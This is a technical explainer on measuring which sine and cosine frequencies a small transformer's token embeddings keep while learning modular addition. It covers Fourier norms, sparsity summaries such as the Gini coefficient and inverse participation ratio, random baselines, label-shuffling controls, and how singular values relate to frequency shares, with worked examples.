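# Measuring which frequencies a model keeps: singular values and Fourier norms of token embeddings during training

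## Modular addition, grokking and the embedding matrix

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock face, where the modulus is 12, five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. Given two whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1, the task is to compute (a + b) mod p, the remainder when a + b is divided by the modulus p. Researchers use this task to study how neural networks learn because a very small network can master it. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) compare such networks to fruit flies in neuroscience, which are small enough for researchers to map all their neural connections.

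A network that has learned modular addition usually represents each number by a few sine and cosine waves. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this by reverse-engineering the weights of a trained network in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The waves already appear in the embedding matrix, the network's first table of weights. Measuring the size of each wave and the matrix's singular values repeatedly during training tracks the waves as they emerge. The singular values are the strengths of the mutually orthogonal directions that make up the matrix.

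### From numbers to vectors

The network receives each number as a token, one symbol from a fixed list, rather than as a quantity. Nothing about the token for 37 marks it as a neighbour of 38. The embedding matrix, E, has p rows and d columns, and row a is the learned vector for the number a. Nanda and colleagues chose p = 113 and d = 128, so E has 113 × 128 = 14,464 entries, all random when training starts.

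E has one row for each number, as in *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026), whereas Nanda and colleagues use one column for each number. E does not include the learned vector for the "=" token that ends each input, because that vector is the same for every sum.

Each row of E can hold any 128 numbers, so the 113 values in a column, one for each number a, can follow a smooth wave or vary at random. Nothing in the design of the network favours waves at this point, so any that appear come from training.

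The rest of the network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks used in language models. It adds a learned vector for each token's position to that token's vector. An attention layer with four heads then gathers information about a and b at the position of the "=" token. The result goes through the MLP, a layer of 512 neurons that each output zero when their input is negative. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the neurons' outputs into 113 scores called logits, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit.

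### Training, memorising and grokking

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Nanda and colleagues trained on a random 30% of them, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. The loss increases as the network assigns a lower probability to the right answer. It is about 4.7 for a network that spreads its probability evenly over the 113 answers, and almost zero for one that is always certain and right. Training loss is the average over the training sums, and test loss is the average over the held-out sums, which don't affect the weights.

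The optimiser, AdamW, adjusts the weights slightly at each step to lower the training loss. The learning rate, which scales these adjustments, was 0.001, and the weight decay was 1. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step, so a weight stays large only if the adjustments that lower the loss keep counteracting the shrinkage. Each step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch (a full pass through the training data), and the run lasted 40,000 epochs.

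In all five runs that Nanda and colleagues made with these settings, the network had memorised the training sums by about epoch 1,400. Its answers to the held-out sums stayed poor for thousands more epochs, until test accuracy climbed to nearly 100% around epoch 10,000. Generalisation that comes long after a network has fitted its training examples is called grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022.

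Whether a network groks depends on the amount of training data, the regularisation (a pressure towards simpler weights) and the modulus p. The networks of Nanda and colleagues generalised without delay when trained on 60% or more of the sums, but had not generalised by epoch 40,000 when trained on 10% or 20%. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, they did not grok. At p = 53, the networks never generalised with the usual weight decay of 1 but did with a value of 5. At p = 401, the network generalised immediately.

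The delay also varies a lot between runs that differ only in their random starting weights. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a wider one-layer transformer on 20% of the sums for p = 97, with five random starts. The gap between 99% training accuracy and 99% test accuracy ranged from 30,000 to 76,000 steps. They also report that grokking occurs only within a narrow range of weight decay. The epoch 10,000 figure is therefore specific to one set-up. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, still start from that set-up's one-layer transformer, with d = 128, four heads and 512 neurons, and 113 is one of their three moduli.

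### Addition on a circle

Waves suit this task because modular addition is equivalent to rotation around a circle. Suppose the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a unit circle, with the number a at the angle 2πa/113. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a sum of 113 or more wraps around to the correct position automatically. The coordinates of each point are the cosine and sine of its angle.

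At frequency k, the number a is at angle 2πka/p on a circle, so consecutive numbers need not be next to each other. For p = 113 and k = 14, each step from one number to the next covers 14/113 of a full turn. All 113 numbers still land on different points because 113 is prime. Frequencies k and 113 − k give mirror images of the same circle, which leaves 56 distinct nonzero frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues found that their network computes its answer in the following way, where w stands for 2πk/p:

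1. The embedding matrix supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for a handful of frequencies.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values together and combine the products into the cosine and sine of the summed angle: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each candidate answer c, the output matrices form cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). This equals 1, its highest possible value, when c is the right answer.
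4. The same matrices add up the results for the different frequencies, and the total is the score of c.

Step 1 is a table look-up, and steps 3 and 4 are weighted sums, which a matrix performs directly. Only the multiplication in step 2 needs the non-linear parts of the network. Most of the neurons specialise in this multiplication. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula using the waves of a single frequency accounts for over 85% of the variation in the neuron's output.

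The main network in the 2023 work used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues called its key frequencies. A sum of five cosines of a + b − c, one at each key frequency, has only five adjustable numbers but accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores across all 12,769 sums and 113 candidate answers. The method also appears outside transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that had learned to add numbers given as pictures.

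### Why one frequency is not enough

A single frequency scores the right answer highest, but only by a small margin. At frequency 14, a candidate answer that is off by 8 lands next to the correct one on the circle, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full 113. It scores cos(2π × 112/113) = 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer lands almost opposite the correct one and scores −0.990. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives the wrong answer about 0.01 and the right answer 2.

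The waves at frequencies 14 and 35 don't rule out an error of 16, which scores 0.994 on the first and 0.962 on the second. A third wave, at frequency 52, is needed to lower its total, and contributes −0.65. (Nanda and colleagues print −0.56, apparently with two digits swapped.) The full sums, with all five waves weighted equally, are as follows.

| Frequency | Right answer | Off by 8 | Off by 16 |
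|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than the 2.59 in the last column. The trained network does not weight its waves exactly equally, so its actual margins differ somewhat.

Choosing a different single frequency would not help. Because 113 is prime, every frequency puts some wrong answer one place away from the right one, with a score of 0.998, and changing the frequency only changes which wrong answer that is.

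One circle can be enough for perfect accuracy, because even a lead of 0.0015 puts the right answer first. For p = 67, Pearce and colleagues built a single-circle embedding by hand, and a network with five neurons then answered every sum correctly. But the loss rewards confidence as well as correctness. To put the right answer 10 points ahead of its closest rival, a network with one frequency at p = 113 would have to multiply its wave by about 6,500. With the five waves in the table, a factor of a little over 4 is enough. Large factors need large weights, which weight decay penalises. Pearce and colleagues give this as the reason their trained networks use several frequencies.

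The key frequencies vary from one training run to another. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with the same settings, and each had three or four key frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53.

A network can also use every frequency. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 512 neurons on all the sums for p = 23. It had no learned embedding, so the tokens fed straight into the neurons. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and together they covered all 11. He, Wang and colleagues describe the result as a majority vote. Each neuron's output contains the wave that peaks at the right answer, along with error terms that depend on the neuron's phase, the point at which its wave starts. The phases spread out evenly around the circle, so these error terms cancel when the network adds up the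 neurons' outputs.

Even then, He et al. prove that in an idealised version of the network, two wrong answers keep half the advantage of the right one. These are the doubles of the two inputs, so for 3 + 5, the answers 6 and 10 each have half the advantage of 8. The right answer's lead is still large enough for the network to answer correctly once its weights have grown. Modular addition therefore does not require a short list of frequencies, although some networks that solve it use one.

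### Progress measures

The test loss doesn't reflect any useful learning during the long period before grokking. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) reported a similar pattern in a different task in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. They trained networks to determine whether a few particular bits in a long random string contained an odd or even number of ones, without specifying which bits were relevant. The error stayed flat for most of the training and then fell abruptly.

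In a million short trials, no run finished very early, as some should have if training searched blindly for the solution. Barak and colleagues then found that the largest change in any single weight since the start of training rose gradually while the error stayed flat. They proposed the term "progress measure" for such a quantity, which can be computed from the state of the training and predicts how long success will take.

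Nanda and colleagues use "progress measure" to mean a quantity that changes smoothly before a sudden change in performance and is causally connected with it. The causal condition is the harder one to meet, because many quantities change during training, and one can change before grokking without helping to cause it.

Their two main progress measures use the network's output scores and rely on key frequencies taken from the finished network. The embedding matrix is much easier to get at, because it can be read from weights saved at any point in training, without running the network. But it is only the first stage of the computation, and later layers may not use everything in it. In the main 2023 network, the embedding had a noticeable component at six frequencies, but the later layers made significant use of only five.

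## Measuring how much of each frequency an embedding contains

Each column of the embedding matrix holds one value for every number from 0 to p − 1. Any such list of values is a sum of sine and cosine waves, and a Fourier transform finds the size of each wave. Pooling these sizes across all columns gives the amount of each frequency in the whole matrix.

### The Fourier basis and the Fourier norm

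For an odd modulus p, the Fourier basis is a set of p vectors, each with one entry for every number a:

- The constant vector has the entry 1/√p for every a.
- The cosine vectors cₖ have the entries √(2/p) cos(2πka/p), for frequencies k = 1 to (p − 1)/2.
- The sine vectors sₖ have the entries √(2/p) sin(2πka/p), for the same frequencies.

For p = 113, that makes 1 + 56 + 56 = 113 vectors. They are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying any two different ones entry by entry and adding up the products gives zero. The squared entries of an unscaled sine or cosine wave add up to p/2, so multiplying the wave by √(2/p) gives it a length of 1.

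The measurement has five steps:

1. Drop the row for the "=" token, which leaves the p × d matrix E.
2. Subtract the mean row from every row, so that each column averages zero.
3. Multiply E by the basis vectors along the number axis. For frequency k, this gives two lists of d coefficients, cₖᵀE and sₖᵀE, with one coefficient for each column.
4. Combine cosine and sine by adding the squares of the two coefficients in each column.
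5. Add up the results over the d columns and take the square root.

The outcome is the Fourier norm of frequency k:

Nₖ = √(‖cₖᵀE‖² + ‖sₖᵀE‖²)

The frequency share is Nₖ² divided by the sum of the squared Fourier norms of all (p − 1)/2 frequencies.

Leaving the "=" row in may not cause an error, because a Fourier routine can run on 114 rows as well as 113, but its waves will have the wrong length. A wave that completes 52 cycles over 113 numbers completes about 52.46 over 114 rows, so a single peak at frequency 52 splits between 52 and 53.

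The mean row is the part of the embedding that all the numbers share, so it can't help the network tell them apart. Every wave adds up to zero over the p numbers, so subtracting the mean row leaves the Fourier norms unchanged and removes only the constant component from the total.

The choice of axis in step 3 is easy to get wrong. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, a notebook that replicates the 2023 analysis, found it counterintuitive at first to look at columns instead of rows. The order of the 128 entries in a row is arbitrary. Shuffling the columns of E, along with the matching weights elsewhere in the network, would leave the network's answers unchanged but destroy any wave running along a row. The order of the numbers, which run down each column, comes from the task. Fourier norms don't change when the columns are reordered or under any rotation of the d-dimensional space.

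The Fourier norm combines the cosine and sine components at each frequency because the split between them depends only on where the wave starts. Shifting a pure cosine by an eighth of a cycle makes it half cosine and half sine, as measured by squared size, but leaves the combined norm unchanged. However, if an embedding contained only the cosine at some frequency, it would place the numbers along a line instead of around a circle, and the Fourier norm would not show the difference. Balcells plots the cosine and sine components separately, which makes this difference visible.

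### Why the squared norms add up

Stack the p basis vectors as the rows of a square matrix F. Because the vectors are orthonormal, FᵀF is the identity matrix. Writing ‖E‖² for the sum of the squares of all the entries of E,

‖FE‖² = trace(EᵀFᵀFE) = trace(EᵀE) = ‖E‖²

In other words, F rotates or reflects each column without changing its length. The rows of FE are the lists of coefficients from step 3, along with one for the constant vector, which is zero after centring. Grouping the rows by frequency gives

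N₁² + N₂² + … = ‖E‖²

for the centred matrix. This is a form of Parseval's theorem, and it is what makes the frequency shares add up to 100%.

The identity is a useful check on code, but it doesn't detect the common mistake of multiplying by the transpose of F instead of F. Because F is square, this causes no error message, and the total is preserved even though the individual norms are wrong. Running the code on an embedding with a known frequency will catch the mistake.

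Many Fourier routines return an unscaled complex number for each frequency from 0 to p − 1. If Xₖ is the result at frequency k for one column, that column contributes 2|Xₖ|²/p to Nₖ². The results at frequencies k and p − k have equal magnitudes, so Nanda and colleagues plotted only the first 56 frequencies.

### A worked example with five numbers

For p = 5 there are only two frequencies, 1 and 2. The example embedding has two columns and places the number a on the unit circle at (cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5)). For comparison, the last column of the table shows an unscaled wave of frequency 2.

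| Number a | First column of E | Second column of E | cos(4πa/5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.309 | 0.951 | −0.809 |
| 2 | −0.809 | 0.588 | 0.309 |
| 3 | −0.809 | −0.588 | 0.309 |
| 4 | 0.309 | −0.951 | −0.809 |

Both columns of E sum to zero, so the mean row is already zero. The squares of the first column sum to 2.5, so its coefficient is √(2/5) × 2.5 = 1.581 for the frequency-1 cosine and zero for the sine. The second column's coefficients are zero for the cosine and 1.581 for the sine. Therefore N₁² = 1.581² + 1.581² = 5, and N₁ = 2.236.

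At frequency 2, multiplying the first column of E by the last column of the table gives 1 and four values of −0.25, which sum to zero. The other three coefficients at this frequency are also zero, so N₂ = 0 and frequency 1 has a share of 100%. The total is also correct, since E has five rows of length 1 and therefore ‖E‖² = 5.

### The baseline for a random embedding

Interpreting a share requires knowing what it would be in an untrained embedding. If the entries of E are independent, normally distributed random values with variance σ², the coefficients in an orthonormal basis have the same distribution. Each squared Fourier norm is the sum of 2d squared coefficients. For d = 128, that is 256 coefficients, so the squared norm has a mean of 256σ² and a standard deviation of about 22.6σ², or about 9% of the mean. In general, the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is 1/√d.

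For p = 113, each of the 56 frequencies therefore has a share near 1/56, or 1.8%, and most shares lie between 1.6% and 1.95%. The largest of the 56 is usually around 2.2% by chance, so a peak of that height is not a sign of learning. A share of 3% would be almost eight standard deviations above the mean.

The baseline share of each frequency depends on the set-up. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* tracks the Fourier spectrum of an embedding for p = 197, where each of the 98 frequencies starts with a share of about 1.0%. In the transformer that Manir and Rupa trained, with p = 97 and d = 512, the baseline is 2.1% and the relative spread is only 4.4%.

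A study of training needs both shares and norms because they don't always change together. If weight decay halves every entry of E, all the Fourier norms halve while the shares stay the same. If it halves the norm of every frequency except one, which shrinks by only a tenth, that frequency's share rises even though its norm falls.

### Norms or squared norms

Nanda and colleagues plotted the norms of the Fourier components, while Balcells plotted the squared norms but labeled the axis "Norm". The same weights can therefore look quite different under the two conventions.

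For example, an embedding for p = 113 might have a norm of 5 for four frequencies and a norm of 1 for the other 52. The squared norms then add up to 100 for the four peaks and 52 for the background, so the background holds 34% of the total. Computing shares requires squares, because norms don't add up, but a plot of squares makes an embedding look cleaner than a plot of norms does. In a plot of norms, the background is a fifth as high as the peaks. In a plot of squared norms it is only a twenty-fifth as high, and the embedding seems to contain almost nothing but the four frequencies.

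### Single-number summaries

Researchers who follow an embedding over thousands of training steps often reduce its spectrum to one number. Three summaries suit this purpose.

The Gini coefficient comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. For n values sorted from smallest to largest, x₁ to xₙ, with the sum S, it is

G = 1 − (2/n) × Σ (xᵢ/S)(n − i + ½)

It is 0 when all the values are equal. When m of the n values are equal and the rest are zero, it is 1 − m/n, so equal nonzero values at four of 56 frequencies, with zeros elsewhere, give 1 − 4/56 = 0.93.

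Nanda and colleagues applied the Gini coefficient to the norms of the Fourier components. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) removes the constant term and applies the coefficient to the squared norms. The two versions agree for a flat spectrum and for a few equal frequencies with no background, but they can differ widely between these extremes, so values from the two papers are not comparable. For the embedding with four norms of 5 and 52 norms of 1, the Gini coefficient is 0.21 on norms and 0.59 on squared norms.

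The inverse participation ratio is the sum of the squared frequency shares. If m frequencies have equal shares, the ratio is 1/m, so four frequencies give 0.25 and a flat spectrum of 56 gives about 0.018. Its reciprocal is a rough count of the frequencies present. Gromov took the ratio from the physics of localisation, which studies how far a wave spreads through a material, and applied it to modular addition in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023).

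The simplest summary is the combined share of the top few frequencies, such as the top five. It is easy to interpret, but it fixes the number of frequencies in advance, so the top-five share is 100% whether the embedding contains one frequency or four. It also starts slightly above the flat value of 5/56, or 8.9%, because the five largest shares of a random embedding are above average.

The table compares the summaries for p = 113. The random case has d = 128, and its values are approximate averages.

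| Spectrum | Gini, norms | Gini, squared norms | Inverse participation ratio | Top-five share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frequency | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 | 100% |
| Four equal frequencies | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 100% |
| Four norms of 5, 52 norms of 1 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 66% |
| Random embedding | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 10% |
| Flat spectrum | 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 8.9% |

The Gini coefficient of the norms barely changes when an embedding goes from one frequency to four, whereas the inverse participation ratio falls from 1 to 0.25. The Gini coefficient is much more sensitive to a weak background, so it is better for tracking the removal of leftover noise than for counting frequencies.

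Nanda and colleagues cite Hurley and Rickard for the Gini coefficient. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008), Hurley and Rickard tested common measures against six criteria, and the Gini coefficient met them all. The Hoyer measure, which compares the sum of the values with the square root of the sum of their squares, also meets all six when the number of values is fixed. Frequency shares always add up to 1, so the Hoyer measure of the shares ranks spectra in the same order as the inverse participation ratio. Their comparison therefore gives no reason to prefer the Gini coefficient when the modulus is fixed.

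### Differences in how papers compute the inverse participation ratio

Published values of the inverse participation ratio depend on what counts as one entry. If each frequency counts once, a single wave has a value of 1. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives 1 for its exact periodic solution. If the cosine and sine are separate entries, a single wave's value ranges from 1/2, for equal parts cosine and sine, to 1, for a pure cosine or pure sine. Listing k and p − k separately gives exactly 1/2 for a single wave.

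In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer for p = 113. They reported mean values of 0.43 for networks that had grokked and 0.53 for networks that had learned steadily. Under the 1/m rule, these values would correspond to about two frequencies for each neuron. They instead interpret the values as close to 1/2, with each neuron mainly processing the cosine and sine of one frequency.

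Their values also describe single neurons. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) likewise uses the ratio to measure how periodic each neuron's weights are. An average over neurons can differ greatly from the value for a pooled spectrum. Each neuron in the p = 23 network of He and colleagues uses a single frequency, so the average over neurons would be close to 1 if each frequency is counted once. If the neurons were spread evenly over the 11 frequencies, the pooled value would be 1/11, the same as for a flat spectrum, and would not show that each neuron uses a single frequency.

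Pooling is still the safer choice for a transformer's embedding, because the embedding's columns have no special status and a rotation can mix several frequencies into each one. Balcells took the Fourier transform of a single column of the trained embedding and found a handful of frequencies.

### The frequencies in trained embeddings

In the main network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the trained embedding had a sizeable norm at only six of the 56 frequencies. Five of those six are the network's key frequencies. If all six had equal norms and the rest were zero, each would have a share of 16.7%, more than nine times the random baseline.

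The other four networks that Nanda and colleagues trained, from different random seeds, also had embeddings concentrated on a few frequencies. The lists below come from the matrix that connects the neurons to the output scores, so they contain the frequencies the networks used for their answers. The embeddings may contain other frequencies too.

| Network | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
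| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Frequencies 31, 42 and 52 each appear in two networks, and no frequency appears in three. If each network had drawn its frequencies at random from the 56, we would expect 2.8 matches between pairs of networks, close to the three observed. The data show no sign that the networks prefer particular frequencies, though five networks are too few to rule out a mild preference.

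Before training, every frequency has the same chance of becoming a key frequency, because the task is symmetric. Relabelling every number a as 2a mod 113 leaves addition intact, since 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), but it turns a wave of frequency 28 into a wave of frequency 14. Because 113 is prime, some relabelling of this kind turns any frequency into any other. The network starts from random vectors, and relabelling the numbers doesn't change the distribution of those vectors.

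Averaging each frequency's share over many runs would therefore bring all 56 shares towards 1.8%, even if every embedding were sparse. Sorting each run's shares from largest to smallest before averaging avoids this problem. The single-number summaries also avoid it, because they don't depend on which frequencies are large.

Treating frequencies as equally strong is a convenient idealisation. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) offers some support for it with a simulation, based on simplified equations for training after memorisation, in which the norms of the Fourier features became equal. Real networks can be less even, at least in their later layers. In the network from seed 2, the neurons' combined output was more than three times as strong at frequency 44 as at frequency 40.

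Nanda and colleagues also reported Gini coefficients for embeddings from other set-ups, which ranged from 0.55 to 0.80 for networks trained with weight decay. These are well above the 0.02 of a random embedding but below the 0.93 of four equal frequencies. The coefficient was not closely related to the number of key frequencies. A network trained on 80% of the sums had only two, but its Gini coefficient of 0.62 was lower than those of similar networks with three to five. The coefficient also depends on the modulus. For p = 53 there are only 26 frequencies, so four equal ones give at most 0.85.

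Networks trained with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step, had much lower Gini coefficients, between 0.19 and 0.26. Nanda and colleagues describe these embeddings as not sparse. They suggest that the networks may have needed more training, and that dropout forces a network to keep redundant copies of what it has learned. All the networks still answered at least about 99.6% of the held-out sums correctly.

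"Not sparse" may be too strong, though. The example with four norms of 5 and 52 norms of 1 has a Gini coefficient of 0.21, within the range for dropout, and its four strongest frequencies hold two thirds of the squared norm. The dropout embeddings could have a similar shape, with a few strong frequencies above a broad background. The frequency shares would show whether they do, which the Gini coefficients alone can't.

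## Computing singular values and relating them to frequencies

Fourier norms measure an embedding against waves that the researcher chose in advance. The singular value decomposition (SVD) instead finds the directions along which the embedding varies most, whatever pattern the variation follows, and the singular values measure how much it varies along each direction. An embedding built from a few waves has only a few large singular values. Other embeddings can too, because reordering the tokens can break up the waves without changing the singular values.

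### What a singular value measures

The SVD splits the centred matrix E into a sum:

E = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a direction in the d-dimensional embedding space, and each u is a list of p values, one for each number. All these vectors have length 1. The v's are orthogonal to one another, and so are the u's. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are nonnegative and ordered from largest to smallest.

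The first term comes from projecting all p rows onto a line through the centre of the embedding space. The direction v₁ is the one that maximises the sum of the squared positions along the line. The singular value σ₁ is the square root of that maximum sum, and σ₁u₁ is the list of positions. Each later term comes from the same search among directions orthogonal to the earlier ones. Dividing a singular value by √p gives the typical (root-mean-square) distance of the numbers from the centre along the corresponding direction.

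The squared singular values and the squared Fourier norms are two ways of dividing the same total, ‖E‖², so comparing their sums is a quick check on the code for both. A 113 × 128 matrix has at most 113 non-zero singular values, and centring reduces this maximum to 112.

### Circles, ellipses and lines

Suppose an embedding places the numbers on a circle of radius r at frequency k. If x and y are two orthogonal directions of length 1, the row for the number a is

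r cos(2πka/p) x + r sin(2πka/p) y

The basis vectors cₖ and sₖ contain the same waves multiplied by √(2/p), so the whole matrix is

E = r√(p/2) cₖxᵀ + r√(p/2) sₖyᵀ

This has the form of an SVD, since cₖ and sₖ are orthogonal and so are x and y. A circle therefore has two equal singular values, r√(p/2). For the circle of radius 1, both are √2.5 = 1.581 at p = 5 and would be 7.52 at p = 113.

An embedding with a single frequency generally traces an ellipse rather than a circle, because its cosine and sine parts can have different lengths and need not be orthogonal. If the ellipse's semi-axes have lengths r₁ and r₂, the singular values are r₁√(p/2) and r₂√(p/2). If the ellipse flattens to a line segment, one of these singular values is zero.

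Singular values can distinguish a circle from a line with the same Fourier norm. At p = 113, a circle of radius 1 has two singular values of 7.52, and a line with a half-length of √2 has singular values of 10.63 and 0. Both have a Fourier norm of 10.63.

An embedding with m frequencies has at most 2m non-zero singular values, because only 2m of the basis waves contribute to it. If each frequency has its own plane, orthogonal to the others, each contributes one pair of non-zero singular values. If the planes overlap, the values change, and there can be fewer than 2m non-zero ones. For example, two circles at different frequencies in the same plane give only two non-zero singular values in total.

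### The exact relation

The Fourier coefficients of the embedding are the rows of FE, with one row for each cosine or sine wave. Multiplying FE by its own transpose gives a p × p matrix:

G = (FE)(FE)ᵀ = F(EEᵀ)Fᵀ

Each diagonal entry of G is the squared length of one row of FE. These entries are the squared Fourier norms with cosine and sine kept separate, so adding the two entries for frequency k gives Nₖ². Because F is orthogonal, G has the same eigenvalues as EEᵀ, which are the squared singular values of E, padded with zeros if there are fewer than p.

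The two spectra are therefore related in the same way as the diagonal entries and eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix, which the Schur–Horn theorem describes. Both lists have the same total, and when each is sorted from largest to smallest, the sum of the first j diagonal entries is at most the sum of the first j eigenvalues, for any j. So the singular spectrum is always at least as concentrated as the Fourier spectrum.

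The reason is that each diagonal entry is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. For a wave f, which can be any cosine or sine in the basis, the entry is

(f·u₁)²σ₁² + (f·u₂)²σ₂² + …

For each wave, the weights sum to 1 over a complete set of u's, and for each u, they sum to 1 over the waves. Averaging with such weights cannot make a list less even. The two lists match if and only if the off-diagonal entries of G are all zero, meaning that every wave has a direction to itself.

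The top m frequencies therefore cannot hold a larger share of the total than the top 2m squared singular values, so few frequencies imply few large singular values. The converse does not hold. Horn proved the second half of the theorem, which states that every diagonal satisfying these conditions occurs for some matrix with the given eigenvalues. An embedding with two equal singular values could therefore have a single frequency, a flat Fourier spectrum or anything in between.

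### Shuffling the labels

The circle at p = 5 shows how this can happen. Swapping the rows for 0 and 1 puts 0 at (0.309, 0.951) and 1 at (1, 0). This exchanges two labels without moving any of the five points.

| Measure | Original labels | 0 and 1 swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 1.58, 1.58 | 1.58, 1.58 |
| Squared Fourier norm, frequency 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Squared Fourier norm, frequency 2 | 0 | 2 |
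| Share of frequency 1 | 100% | 60% |

The singular values stay the same because reordering the rows only reorders the entries of each u. But the waves depend on the order of the numbers. The swapped embedding has rank 2 and contains both of the frequencies at p = 5.

This makes label shuffling a useful control for claims about frequencies. The procedure is to put the rows of E in a random order, recompute the frequency shares, and repeat many times. If the original shares are far above the shuffled ones, the embedding has learned something about the order of the numbers, which low rank alone can't show. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) applies the same control to text. Shuffling the words of a document changes their order but preserves the covariance of their embeddings and all the principal components, so any difference between the original and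 shuffled documents must come from word order.

A single swap is too weak a control at p = 113 because it lowers the share of a pure circle by at most about 7 percentage points. A full shuffle lowers the average share to 1/56, or 1.8%, but the shares vary more than in a random embedding. If the embedding has eight equal singular values, the shuffled shares vary by about a third of their mean, and the largest of the 56 is usually between 3% and 4%. A random embedding with 128 columns would almost never reach 3%. The shuffled embedding is the fairer comparison because it has the same singular values as the trained one.

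Low rank can also make a scrambled signal look organised. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, scored how widely a network's hidden units share the same strongest frequency, with 1 meaning that all of them do. The task was modular multiplication, where waves appear only if the numbers are ordered as successive powers of one suitable number. An artificial layer in which every unit had the same frequency scored 1.00 in that order. In random orders its median score was still 0.40, because the scrambled units all lay in the same two-dimensional space and tended to have the same strongest frequency. The right comparison for such a score is its distribution over many random orders, since a wrong order doesn't bring it to zero.

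Shuffling an embedding doesn't change its singular values, so a shuffled control can't show whether the embedding has compressed. Testing for compression requires a comparison with an untrained embedding.

### The random baseline

The singular values of a random matrix vary widely. Consider an N × n matrix, with N ≥ n, whose entries are independent normal values with standard deviation s. By Gordon's theorem, its smallest singular value is on average at least s(√N − √n), and its largest is on average at most s(√N + √n). *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) gives the theorem and a bound showing that values far outside this range are unlikely. According to *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (2010), most singular values of a large random matrix lie in the same range even if its entries are not normal.

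Before any training, the singular values of a 113 × 128 matrix run from about (√128 − √113)s = 0.68s to (√128 + √113)s = 21.9s, where s is the standard deviation of the initial entries, leaving aside the zero that centring creates. The largest is about 30 times the smallest, so a long tail of small singular values is not a sign that the network has discarded anything.

The Fourier norms of the same matrix are nearly equal, at about 16s each. Their contrast with the singular values follows from the Schur–Horn relation. The singular vectors are the directions in which this particular matrix is large or small, while the Fourier waves are unrelated to those directions, so their norms average over them.

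The baseline needs more care for a network's activations than for an embedding matrix that starts out random, because averaging activations over inputs with the same answer can create structure by itself. For this reason, on a task of combining permutations of five objects, Sivasankar's untrained networks had a 95th percentile score of 0.40, compared with 0.08 for pure noise.

### The singular values of a trained embedding

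The research group 575-lab published two training runs with checkpoints, the weights saved at regular intervals. One run follows the p = 113 set-up of Nanda and colleagues. 575-lab reports the results in *Grokking on modular addition*, a model card (the documentation that accompanies a model's files) that has not been peer reviewed.

At the end of the run, four frequencies held 91.8% of the embedding's squared norm: 21 with 27.2%, 44 with 27.1%, 34 with 20.2% and 26 with 17.3%. Four frequencies should give eight large singular values, and the model card lists eight: 6.19, 6.00, 5.63, 5.43, 5.18, 4.85, 4.73 and 4.63.

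It is tempting to pair neighbouring values, with the first two as one circle and the next two as another. The shares show that this is wrong. If the eight values together hold the same 91.8% as the four frequencies, 6.19 and 6.00 would make a circle with a share of 29.7%, and 5.63 and 5.43 would make one with 24.5%. No frequency has either share. A different pairing fits all four:

| Singular values | Combined share | Frequency | Share on the model card |
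|---|---|---|---|
| 6.19 and 5.43 | 27.1% | 21 | 27.2% |
| 6.00 and 5.63 | 27.1% | 44 | 27.1% |
| 5.18 and 4.85 | 20.1% | 34 | 20.2% |
| 4.73 and 4.63 | 17.5% | 26 | 17.3% |

The first two rows could be swapped, since their shares are almost identical. If the pairing is correct, the four circles are slightly elliptical, and the least round is 14% longer than it is wide.

The shares don't prove this pairing, though, because the four largest singular values could each contain a mixture of frequencies 21 and 44. An even mixture would also give each frequency half of the combined total, or 27.1%. Mixtures are likely when singular values are close together. If two circles had exactly the same radius, all four of their singular values would be equal, and any four orthogonal directions in the space they span would be valid singular vectors. An SVD routine would not necessarily return the ones that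 separate the frequencies.

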